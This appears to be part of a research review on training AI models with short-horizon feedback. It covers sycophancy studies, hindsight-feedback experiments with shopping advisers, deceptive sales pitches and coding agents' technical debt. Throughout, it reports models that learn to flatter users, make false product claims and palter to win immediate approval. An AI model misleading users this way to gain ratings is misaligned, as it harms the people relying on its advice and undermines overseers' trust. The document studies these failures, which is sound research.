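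In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot to either endorse or question the participant's actions, and the endorsing version endorsed them about as often as commercial models do.

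The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Effect on | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
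| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, which were most like ordinary use, participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25% and their willingness to make amends fell by about 10%, while their ratings of quality rose by about 9%. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received candid replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. A warmer tone made no significant difference to participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. Who they believed had written the reply made no significant difference either, although they trusted replies less and rated them lower when they believed an AI had written them.

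An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect arises because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. A user who is anxious to be in the right and gets advice that leaves out the other side resembles Merton's actor more closely than the model or the company does. The user has the interest and the emotion, and the advice helps keep the other consequences out of mind. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so they did not realise anything was missing.

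These experiments have limits that matter for the GPT-4o case. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether flattery left people worse off than no advice would have, or whether criticism accounted for part of the difference. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Everyone answered immediately after a single exchange, and what happened to the relationships afterwards is unknown. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings. They established that such ratings would reward sycophancy in these conversations, and inferred that training on them has probably already rewarded it.

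Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against those values, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

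The exceptions were conversations in which the user had already sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say that it had been a mistake. These conversations had a share of thumbs-up well below average. Where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, the share stayed above average, and most of those users still held the belief. Ratings measure benefit better once users can see the harm. If the harm is a mistaken belief, collecting ratings later may not help, because the user may still not know the belief is wrong.

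These are observational data, and people who click the thumbs icons may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer. They separately tested a preference model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite answers that undermine a user's own judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the share of bad ones by much. This preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it favoured such answers less than users' thumbs ratings would suggest. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its primary reward signal had limited sycophancy until the new reward weakened that signal's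 influence.

### Long-term satisfaction and the returning user

OpenAI first announced that it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to test for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testers, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. These later promises directly address the April failure, since they would have given the testers' doubts some influence. The first remedy is harder to assess because neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

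Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this indicates that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It added that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

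Retention, the rate at which users return, covers a longer period than a thumbs-up. Someone who liked an answer on Monday and discovered on Thursday that it was wrong may stay away the following week, which a thumbs-up would not reflect. Retention is a reasonable guide to quality for a tool with an obvious purpose and good competitors, such as a search engine. But it does not distinguish between people who return because the last answer was useful, because their problem persisted, or because they have become dependent on being reassured.

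Retention can favour the worse adviser. Suppose that 100 people ask about a quarrel, and that candid answers would lead 60 of them to settle it and flattering answers only 30. Suppose also that one in five of those who settle their quarrel returns the next week, compared with three in five of those still quarrelling. The candid version then brings back 12 + 24 = 36 people and the flattering version 6 + 42 = 48. In this example, the flattering version retains more users only because it solves fewer problems, not because anyone enjoys flattery. Similarly, the imagined AI therapist in the work of Marklund and colleagues scores best with patients who are never cured.

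The April update is a real example of the difficulty. The candidate that OpenAI launched did best in the A/B test, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Both the short-term measure (preference) and the longer-term one (daily return) favoured the model that OpenAI withdrew days later. Giving more weight to retention would have strengthened the case for launching it. Participants also told Cheng and colleagues that they would rather return to the sycophantic adviser, though a stated intention is weaker evidence than an actual return.

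Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore not a sign of well-being, although the study does not prove that heavy use caused harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more.

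GPT-4o's later history shows how strongly people can become attached to a sycophantic model. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less effusive, and so many users objected to the colder tone that Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported renewed protests when OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as its retirement date. By then only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, but they had used it for a long time and were thoroughly satisfied. Some of them may have been right that it was good for them, but their loyalty and satisfaction are not enough to show whether it was.

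Meanwhile, OpenAI's commercial reasons to watch usage had grown. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reproduces, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example of what to aim for. OpenAI said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. These measures may well prevent another update like April's, but limiting the damage from a short-horizon signal is a more modest aim than replacing the signal with a measure of long-term benefit.

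### Measuring whether a conversation did any good

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one mode, which users could choose, that is trained and evaluated for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next answer. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising or coding but object to it for advice about people's lives. One of their examples is a user who repeatedly asks why a romantic interest has not replied. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer the first time, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from an honest assessment, and that harm will never lower the rating of any single answer.

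Providers rarely see the relevant outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards a goal, because these appear days or weeks after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers ask willing users follow-up questions, using established questionnaires on life satisfaction alongside questions about the particular decision. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after researchers had validated the measures.

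Training needs far more feedback than occasional questionnaires supply. The least demanding of the proposed ways to stretch that feedback is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. This requires no waiting, but the score is still a proxy, and someone must first show that the features predict better outcomes. A more demanding option is to train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and to reward answers for improving the predicted outcome. This helps with credit assignment by spreading a late result over many earlier answers, but as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't specify what counts as a good outcome. The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by the regret or clarity that users later report.

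Even with a perfect questionnaire, a provider would struggle to tell how one conversation affected somebody's life, since it cannot rerun the month with a different answer. But it could extend the A/B tests it already runs by assigning users to two versions at random and questioning both groups a month later. The average difference would show which version had served people better, provided that similar people in each group replied. This would have been useful evidence for a launch decision like the one in April 2025, though it would not produce a reward for each answer. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that followed people over time, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to participants' psychological health or well-being, which a count of thumbs-up ratings would not have shown.

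Critics can fairly object that follow-up data are noisy and invade privacy, and that a company which trains for users' well-being must decide what is good for them. In response, Anderson and colleagues would ask for consent, collect minimal data, and let users overrule the model or leave the mode. This addresses most of the worry about paternalism, but the people who choose an adviser that challenges them are probably not those whom flattery harms most. Everyone else would stay with a model trained on immediate approval.

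Later ratings should help most when users can easily see the outcome, such as when a buyer discovers that a product lacks a feature they needed. Researchers have tested this setting with simulated shoppers, comparing advisers that differed only in whether they were rated immediately or later.

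## Shopping advisers trained on immediate and on later satisfaction

A shopper who asks an online store's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may not find out whether the advice was right until the television arrives. If the store asks for a rating when the chat ends, the rating reflects how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some advisers on such ratings and others on *hindsight feedback*, which raters give after seeing the real or simulated results. The models, tasks and training algorithms were the same under both kinds of feedback, so the experiment provides the controlled comparison that is missing for the GPT-4o update.

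### The task and the scoring rule

The researchers built three settings in which a chatbot advises shoppers: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and the choice of an online course. In each scenario, the adviser sees three options, with a price and eight features for each. A feature may be present, absent or unspecified. The shopper cannot see the features or, in some scenarios, the prices, and can learn about the products only by asking. The shopper also has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

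The advisers were Meta's small open-weight models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcome of each purchase and supplied the ratings. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. In each comparison, the simulated shopper consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and picked the store that had served it better. Under immediate feedback, it picked a store based only on the conversations. Under *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement. Some runs used *oracle hindsight*, which gave the shopper all the outcome information.

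Ratings measure the shopper's satisfaction. To measure whether the advice helped, Liang and colleagues computed a *true utility* for each decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the shopper paid. In one of their scenarios, the shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The scores are as follows if an unspecified feature counts as missing.

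| Decision | Price | 8K resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Buy C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

The shopper asked both advisers the same question. The adviser trained on immediate feedback correctly said that A and C had 8K resolution, but then claimed that B did too and recommended it as the most affordable choice. The shopper bought B and got the worst possible score. The adviser trained with partial hindsight recommended C, which led to the best possible score.

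### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues call the utility that a shopper expects when rating the advice the *foresight value*. Let b(s) be the probability that the shopper, after the conversation, gives to a possible state of the world s, and let U(s) be the utility of the shopper's decision if s is true. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. The *hindsight value* uses the same utilities but takes the probabilities from a simulator, which gives each state a probability w(s):

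hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s).

Suppose the adviser has persuaded the shopper that television B is 95% likely to have 8K resolution. The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the adviser had admitted that B's resolution was not listed, the shopper might have put the chance at 30%, and the foresight value would have been −0.40. The adviser gained 1.3 points only by changing the shopper's beliefs, and immediate feedback rewards it for that.

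The incentive to lie is strongest when nothing in the shop is suitable, because an honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, while a convincing lie has a value of nearly 1. In one such dialogue, the adviser trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that none of the three had it.

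Hindsight removes this gain as long as the simulator never reads the conversation, because nothing the adviser says can then change w(s). The simulator may still be wrong about the product. In the television example, buying B has a higher hindsight value than buying C only if the simulator assigns a probability above about 87% to B having 8K resolution. A simulator that guessed at the resolution would still give C the higher value.

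Liang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the adviser has no incentive to distort the outcome. If the simulator wrongly assigned a 95% probability to B having 8K resolution, the adviser would score best by getting shoppers to buy B, and a false claim about the resolution would help. Hindsight stops training from rewarding a belief for its own sake, but the adviser can still benefit from the simulator's mistakes. The rater also still sees the conversation, so a pleasant manner can raise the rating whatever the outcome.

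### What happened to satisfaction and to utility

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. One of the training methods was PPO, an algorithm in which the model keeps generating new answers and a learned reward model scores them. After PPO training, Llama-2-7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for true utility, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below 0 for true utility, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of these shoppers must have bought something that failed their requirement.

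With partial hindsight, the same model and algorithm produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. With DPO, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, true utility was −0.51 under immediate feedback and 0.18 under partial hindsight. PPO therefore did significantly more damage than DPO under immediate feedback, but not under partial hindsight. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when giving restaurant and course advice.

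Liang and colleagues also tested how accurate the simulator needs to be. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the adviser's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the argument that a rough simulator is good enough, at least when it only has to predict whether a product has a given feature.

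The researchers then tested ten of the marketplace scenarios with 200 people recruited online. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

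| Average result | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, well within chance for groups of 100, so a company that compared the two advisers by customers' ratings at the end of the chat would have found no meaningful difference. For the adviser trained on immediate feedback, customers' immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done. For the other adviser, the correlation was significant, presumably because its customers had accurate information to base their ratings on.

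Participants role-played for about five minutes and didn't spend their own money. The advisers' answers were generated in advance, so the study sampled only ten shopping situations, however many people read each one. The reported p-values, some as small as 4 × 10⁻⁸, come from tests that treat the participants as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the results for other products. But the difference in utility was large and ran in the same direction across the scenarios.

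Training on shopping conversations also changed how honest the models were on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, the models trained with hindsight improved and those trained on immediate feedback got worse. On TrustLLM, a broader benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tests for made-up facts was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. It refused 62% of requests for private data before training, 58% after training on immediate feedback and 71% after training with hindsight. Sycophancy barely changed. One plausible explanation for the gains from hindsight is that an adviser rewarded for admitting that a feature is unspecified becomes more willing to admit ignorance in general, though the researchers did not test this.

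### What the advisers still knew

After training, an adviser might misdescribe a television because it understands the facts less well, or because it no longer bases what it says on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. Their team overlaps with that of the original study, and they re-examined the same trained Llama models, so their work helps explain the original result but does not independently replicate it.

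The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 marketplace scenarios. The adviser's product information showed that the cheapest item had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't say either way. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-3-8B tended to claim that the feature was present largely regardless of this information. When the feature was absent, it made the claim 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

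The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by asking it the question in multiple-choice form and recording the probability it gave each answer. Training changed these beliefs much less than it changed the model's claims. The adviser had mostly kept its knowledge of the product but stopped reporting it. The paper's title takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth.

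Training also made *paltering* more harmful. Paltering means saying something literally true in order to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out its risks, so a check that looks only for false statements would miss it. Other things being equal, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the shopper's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

This is unusually good evidence on Merton's questions. Training rewarded immediate satisfaction. The adviser could have foreseen the shopper's later disappointment, since it had the product table and its multiple-choice answers largely matched it. Its knowledge stayed roughly constant while training made it favor the immediate result more strongly, which is close to the comparison needed to show that interest in the immediate result crowds out thought about later ones. But the researchers measured whether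 the model knew about the feature, not whether it thought about the shopper unpacking the television at home, so the question of crowding out remains open.

### Delay or information

Hindsight ratings are given later than immediate ratings, by a rater who knows more. In these experiments, probably only the added knowledge mattered. Whether the television had 8K resolution was settled before the conversation began and was listed in the adviser's product table, but the shopper still didn't know it when the chat ended.

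Liang and colleagues did not test advisers trained on the judgements of a rater who reads the product table as soon as the chat ends. If those advisers did as well as the ones trained with hindsight, nobody would need to wait for an outcome or simulate one. The paper distinguishes its problem, which it calls human misprediction, from earlier work on raters who cannot see everything an AI system does. But the shopper in its experiment mispredicts because the product details are hidden. Merton would have called this ignorance, and a store could fix it by checking its chatbot's claims against its own catalogue. Someone who asks whether to resign from a job has no such record to check. Later ratings would be most valuable for advice of that kind, but that is also where they are least tested.

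Partial hindsight also leaves out the options the shopper turned down. In another scenario, the shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and B had them for $770. C cost $584, but whether it had them was not specified. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that only A qualified. The shopper bought A, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain, despite having overpaid by $180. True utility was 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, far better than the −1 that the other adviser produced by recommending C. But the claim that only A qualified was false, and the rating could not penalise it. The rater had learned about what Merton called a "further" consequence of the advice, but not about an "other" one, the overpayment.

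The outcomes in these experiments are also only one step away from the advice. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about longer sequences. If the rater sees N steps of what follows, the value of everything still unseen can change the comparison between two advisers by at most

gᴺ⁺¹ × (largest reward − smallest reward) ÷ (1 − g),

where g is the discount factor. With g at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. The theorem shows that enough hindsight is eventually as good as complete hindsight, but it says nothing about whether anyone can simulate fifty steps of a person's life accurately. The researchers themselves note that a simple query to a simulator may not capture a complex process with several stages.

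Using a language model as the shopper is a smaller worry. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of 30 people in each of ten training scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the human majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are few, and a majority vote hides disagreement, but the task is simple enough that close agreement is believable. More importantly, people reacted to the finished advisers much as the theory predicts.

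### Do newer models behave the same way?

The harm from immediate feedback has also appeared in somewhat newer models, though in a weaker form. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real Amazon products. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and training reinforced the one preferred by most of 20 simulated customers, who never found out what the product was like.

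Misrepresentation rose from a low base in both models under both training methods that El and Zou tried. In Qwen it went from 0.91% of pitches to as much as 1.43%, and in Llama from 2.28% to as much as 2.60%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised Llama's misrepresentation only from 2.28% to 2.41%.

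These increases are far smaller than the jump from 11.8% to 67.9% in the earlier Llama model. Newer models may resist the pressure better, but the tasks also differ. El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful, and those models could pitch a whole product by emphasizing its real strengths, whereas the shopping adviser had to answer a direct question about a feature the item lacked. El and Zou's training was also gentler. Attributing the smaller increases to any one of these differences would require an experiment that varies it alone.

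Training on immediate satisfaction does not always reward harm, either. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the predicted satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for something bad for them. One user wanted a reason to start smoking to stay thin. When acting as a therapist, the larger models generally learned to score well without encouraging such users, partly because asking the user a question also raised the score. In a similar setting with a general-purpose chatbot, larger models exploited these users more. A short-horizon objective can thus produce different behaviour depending on the model's role and the cues it picks up about the user.

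Neither team trained a comparison group on later ratings, so their experiments address the problem but do not test the remedy. The evidence that hindsight feedback makes advisers more useful still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were already old and small by the standards of late 2026. The incentive to mislead raters does not depend on a model's size, since any adviser can gain when a rater believes a false claim. It is an open question how far a current model would act on that incentive after much more safety training and alongside other reward signals.

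### Rewarding a whole conversation

Other researchers have lengthened the horizon without showing the rater what happened afterwards. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply and scores the whole conversation against the user's goal. The method can therefore reward a reply that leads to a better result several turns later. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which reviews this line of work, some methods have a judge give one reward to the whole conversation, while others score every turn.

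These methods help if the problem appears later in the conversation, as when a vague answer forces the user to ask again. They would not by themselves have helped the shopper who bought television B, because that shopper was still happy when the conversation ended.

The same limit applies to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which treats the user's next message as a small piece of hindsight. The method compares the probability the model gave its answer with the probability it would have given after seeing that message, and trains the model towards the second. It uses feedback people already give, and it works when they correct the model or complain, but a deceived shopper is more likely to say thank you. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found favourable ratings among misled Claude users.

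Some developers try to include what happens after the conversation. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training Ash partly on a prediction of whether the user will come back. The developers would have preferred to track changes in symptoms, but questionnaires burden users, and those who stop answering bias the results. The software logs every return automatically. Returning is a poor guide to recovery, for the reasons that apply to ChatGPT's retention figures. The developers evidently know this, because they combine the prediction with signals related to users' welfare that limit how the model may bring people back.

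Simulation could in principle fill this gap, as it did for the televisions, but the outcomes that matter most in advice build up over many conversations. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) mentions a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Each of the AI's answers may have been correct, and the specialists might have rated them all highly even after learning how each case turned out.

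## Coding agents that build on their own earlier work

A coding agent can write code that passes every test but makes later tasks harder. Programmers call this problem *technical debt*, because a change that meets an immediate need can require extra work later, much as a loan accrues interest. The quick patch in the earlier worked example would create such debt, but the numbers in that example were invented. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured what happens when real agents have to build on code that agents wrote.

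Most benchmarks for coding agents cannot detect technical debt, because every task starts from human developers' code and ends once the tests have run. Measuring technical debt requires a sequence of tasks and *regression tests*, which check that whatever worked before a change still works after it. Researchers usually make these *hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see or run, so it cannot write its code to fit them.

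### Extending the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own code. It starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, with only the code from its earlier work. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the agent can't see the tests. The researchers ran 15 models with a prompt that told them to solve the problem and keep track of the software packages they used.

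In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint asks it to search Python files for exact text or text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third requires searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it built the whole tool around text patterns, it also has to replace that design at the third. An agent that handles languages through a common interface can simply add new ones.

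Writing for Python alone is not obviously short-sighted, because the agent does not know at the first checkpoint that other languages will follow. A flexible design takes effort and may never be needed, and Merton would have attributed such a mistake to ignorance. Agents' behavior after requirements have started to accumulate is more revealing. On another problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to one function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches and never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

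Orlanski and colleagues measure this kind of decay as *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. They start from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each additional branch or loop. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 30, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 30 × √100 = 300 and the small ones have 3 × √16 = 12 each, so erosion is 300 ÷ 420 = 0.71. If the agent implements a feature by adding ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, its mass becomes 40 × √144 = 480, and erosion rises to 480 ÷ 600 = 0.80.

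Their other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate code elsewhere in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The growth in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem, and the best one passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Agents met the core requirements at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Later checkpoints may be harder, so this drop doesn't show that bad code caused the failures.

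For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each one's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
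| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while the sampled commits may be small changes to a mature one. The difference in the level of verbosity is harder to dismiss, because only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent's code.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for better code, one listing bad habits to avoid and the other requiring a written plan first. With the list, GPT 5.5 wrote much cleaner code than it did by default, and its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But code quality still declined at about the same pace from one checkpoint to the next, except in GPT 5.4, whose code improved slightly over time with the list. The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by about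 12% on average.

Although its code was cleaner, GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. If tangled code were the main obstacle to later work, cutting erosion by more than half should have helped. This is only weak evidence that erosion matters less than it appears to, because the extra instructions may have distracted the model from the task. A better test would give an agent the same later task twice, starting from different code each time.

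### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, published in October 2026, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the code that the project's developers had produced by then and once from the code that it produced itself in the earlier steps. The instructions, model, limits and hidden tests are the same both times. Five agent systems, each with two models, gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

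Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the tests of earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did better by only 1.8 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the results. The gap on the new task also grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

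Pan and colleagues then split the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests before the new task began.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests passed, from developers' code | All tests passed, from agent's code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
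| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. When the researchers also excluded tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved, the agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The disadvantage therefore comes more from broken earlier behaviour than from ugly code, at least for the agent that does the next task.

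Some of the 21.9-point gap follows from the definition, because a test that was already failing counts against the agent unless it repairs the test. But the agents also did worse on the new task itself. In one project, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text, and the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent read its earlier code, copied the faulty logic and failed again. The same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' version.

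If a change breaks an earlier feature, the damage is already there when the task ends. In Merton's terms, it is an "other" consequence of the change rather than a "further" one, so developers could penalise it without a longer horizon, just by running the earlier tests before giving the reward.

Much of this damage also came from agents failing at the immediate task, which is closer to what Merton called error than to sacrificing later goals for immediate ones. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents solved the first task in about 43% of the runs that continued from their own code. More than half of the second tasks therefore started from a failed first attempt, and 28% of all inherited failures followed a step where the agent produced no valid change. A team that ran its tests after every change would have caught many of these failures and sent the work back, so the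 14-point loss would probably be smaller in a well-run project.

The case most like the quick patch comes from a project that parses schedules. The agent had to make the program work under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provided. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the uses that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Later code relied on the module-wide definitions, and when the agent returned for a third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on its version. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the later code came from the project's own history, where programmers already had the developer's definitions to rely on.

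Such cases were too rare to show up in the average. Among tasks that started from clean code, agents failed 36 times only when building on their own code and 53 times only when building on the developers' code. None of the measured features of an agent's earlier change, such as its size or complexity, predicted the 36 failures, though with so few cases the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

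### Code that passes its tests and still causes trouble

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) seems to contradict this result. It looked only at agents' code that passed its tests, and found that building on that code still had a downside.

The CodeThread method turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. The researchers start with the code in which a benchmark asks an agent to fix a bug or add a feature, and empty out the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrites the functions. The researchers keep its version if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and does not already solve the benchmark task. The agent then attempts that task on its own version and, in a separate run, on the original human code. The tests of existing behaviour show no difference between the two versions.

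Patel and colleagues applied this to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes spanning several files. Weighting the published results by the number of tasks gives an average drop of about 5.5 points over 406 tasks. Scores fell most on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), by 8.2 points, and least on bug fixing, by 4.1.

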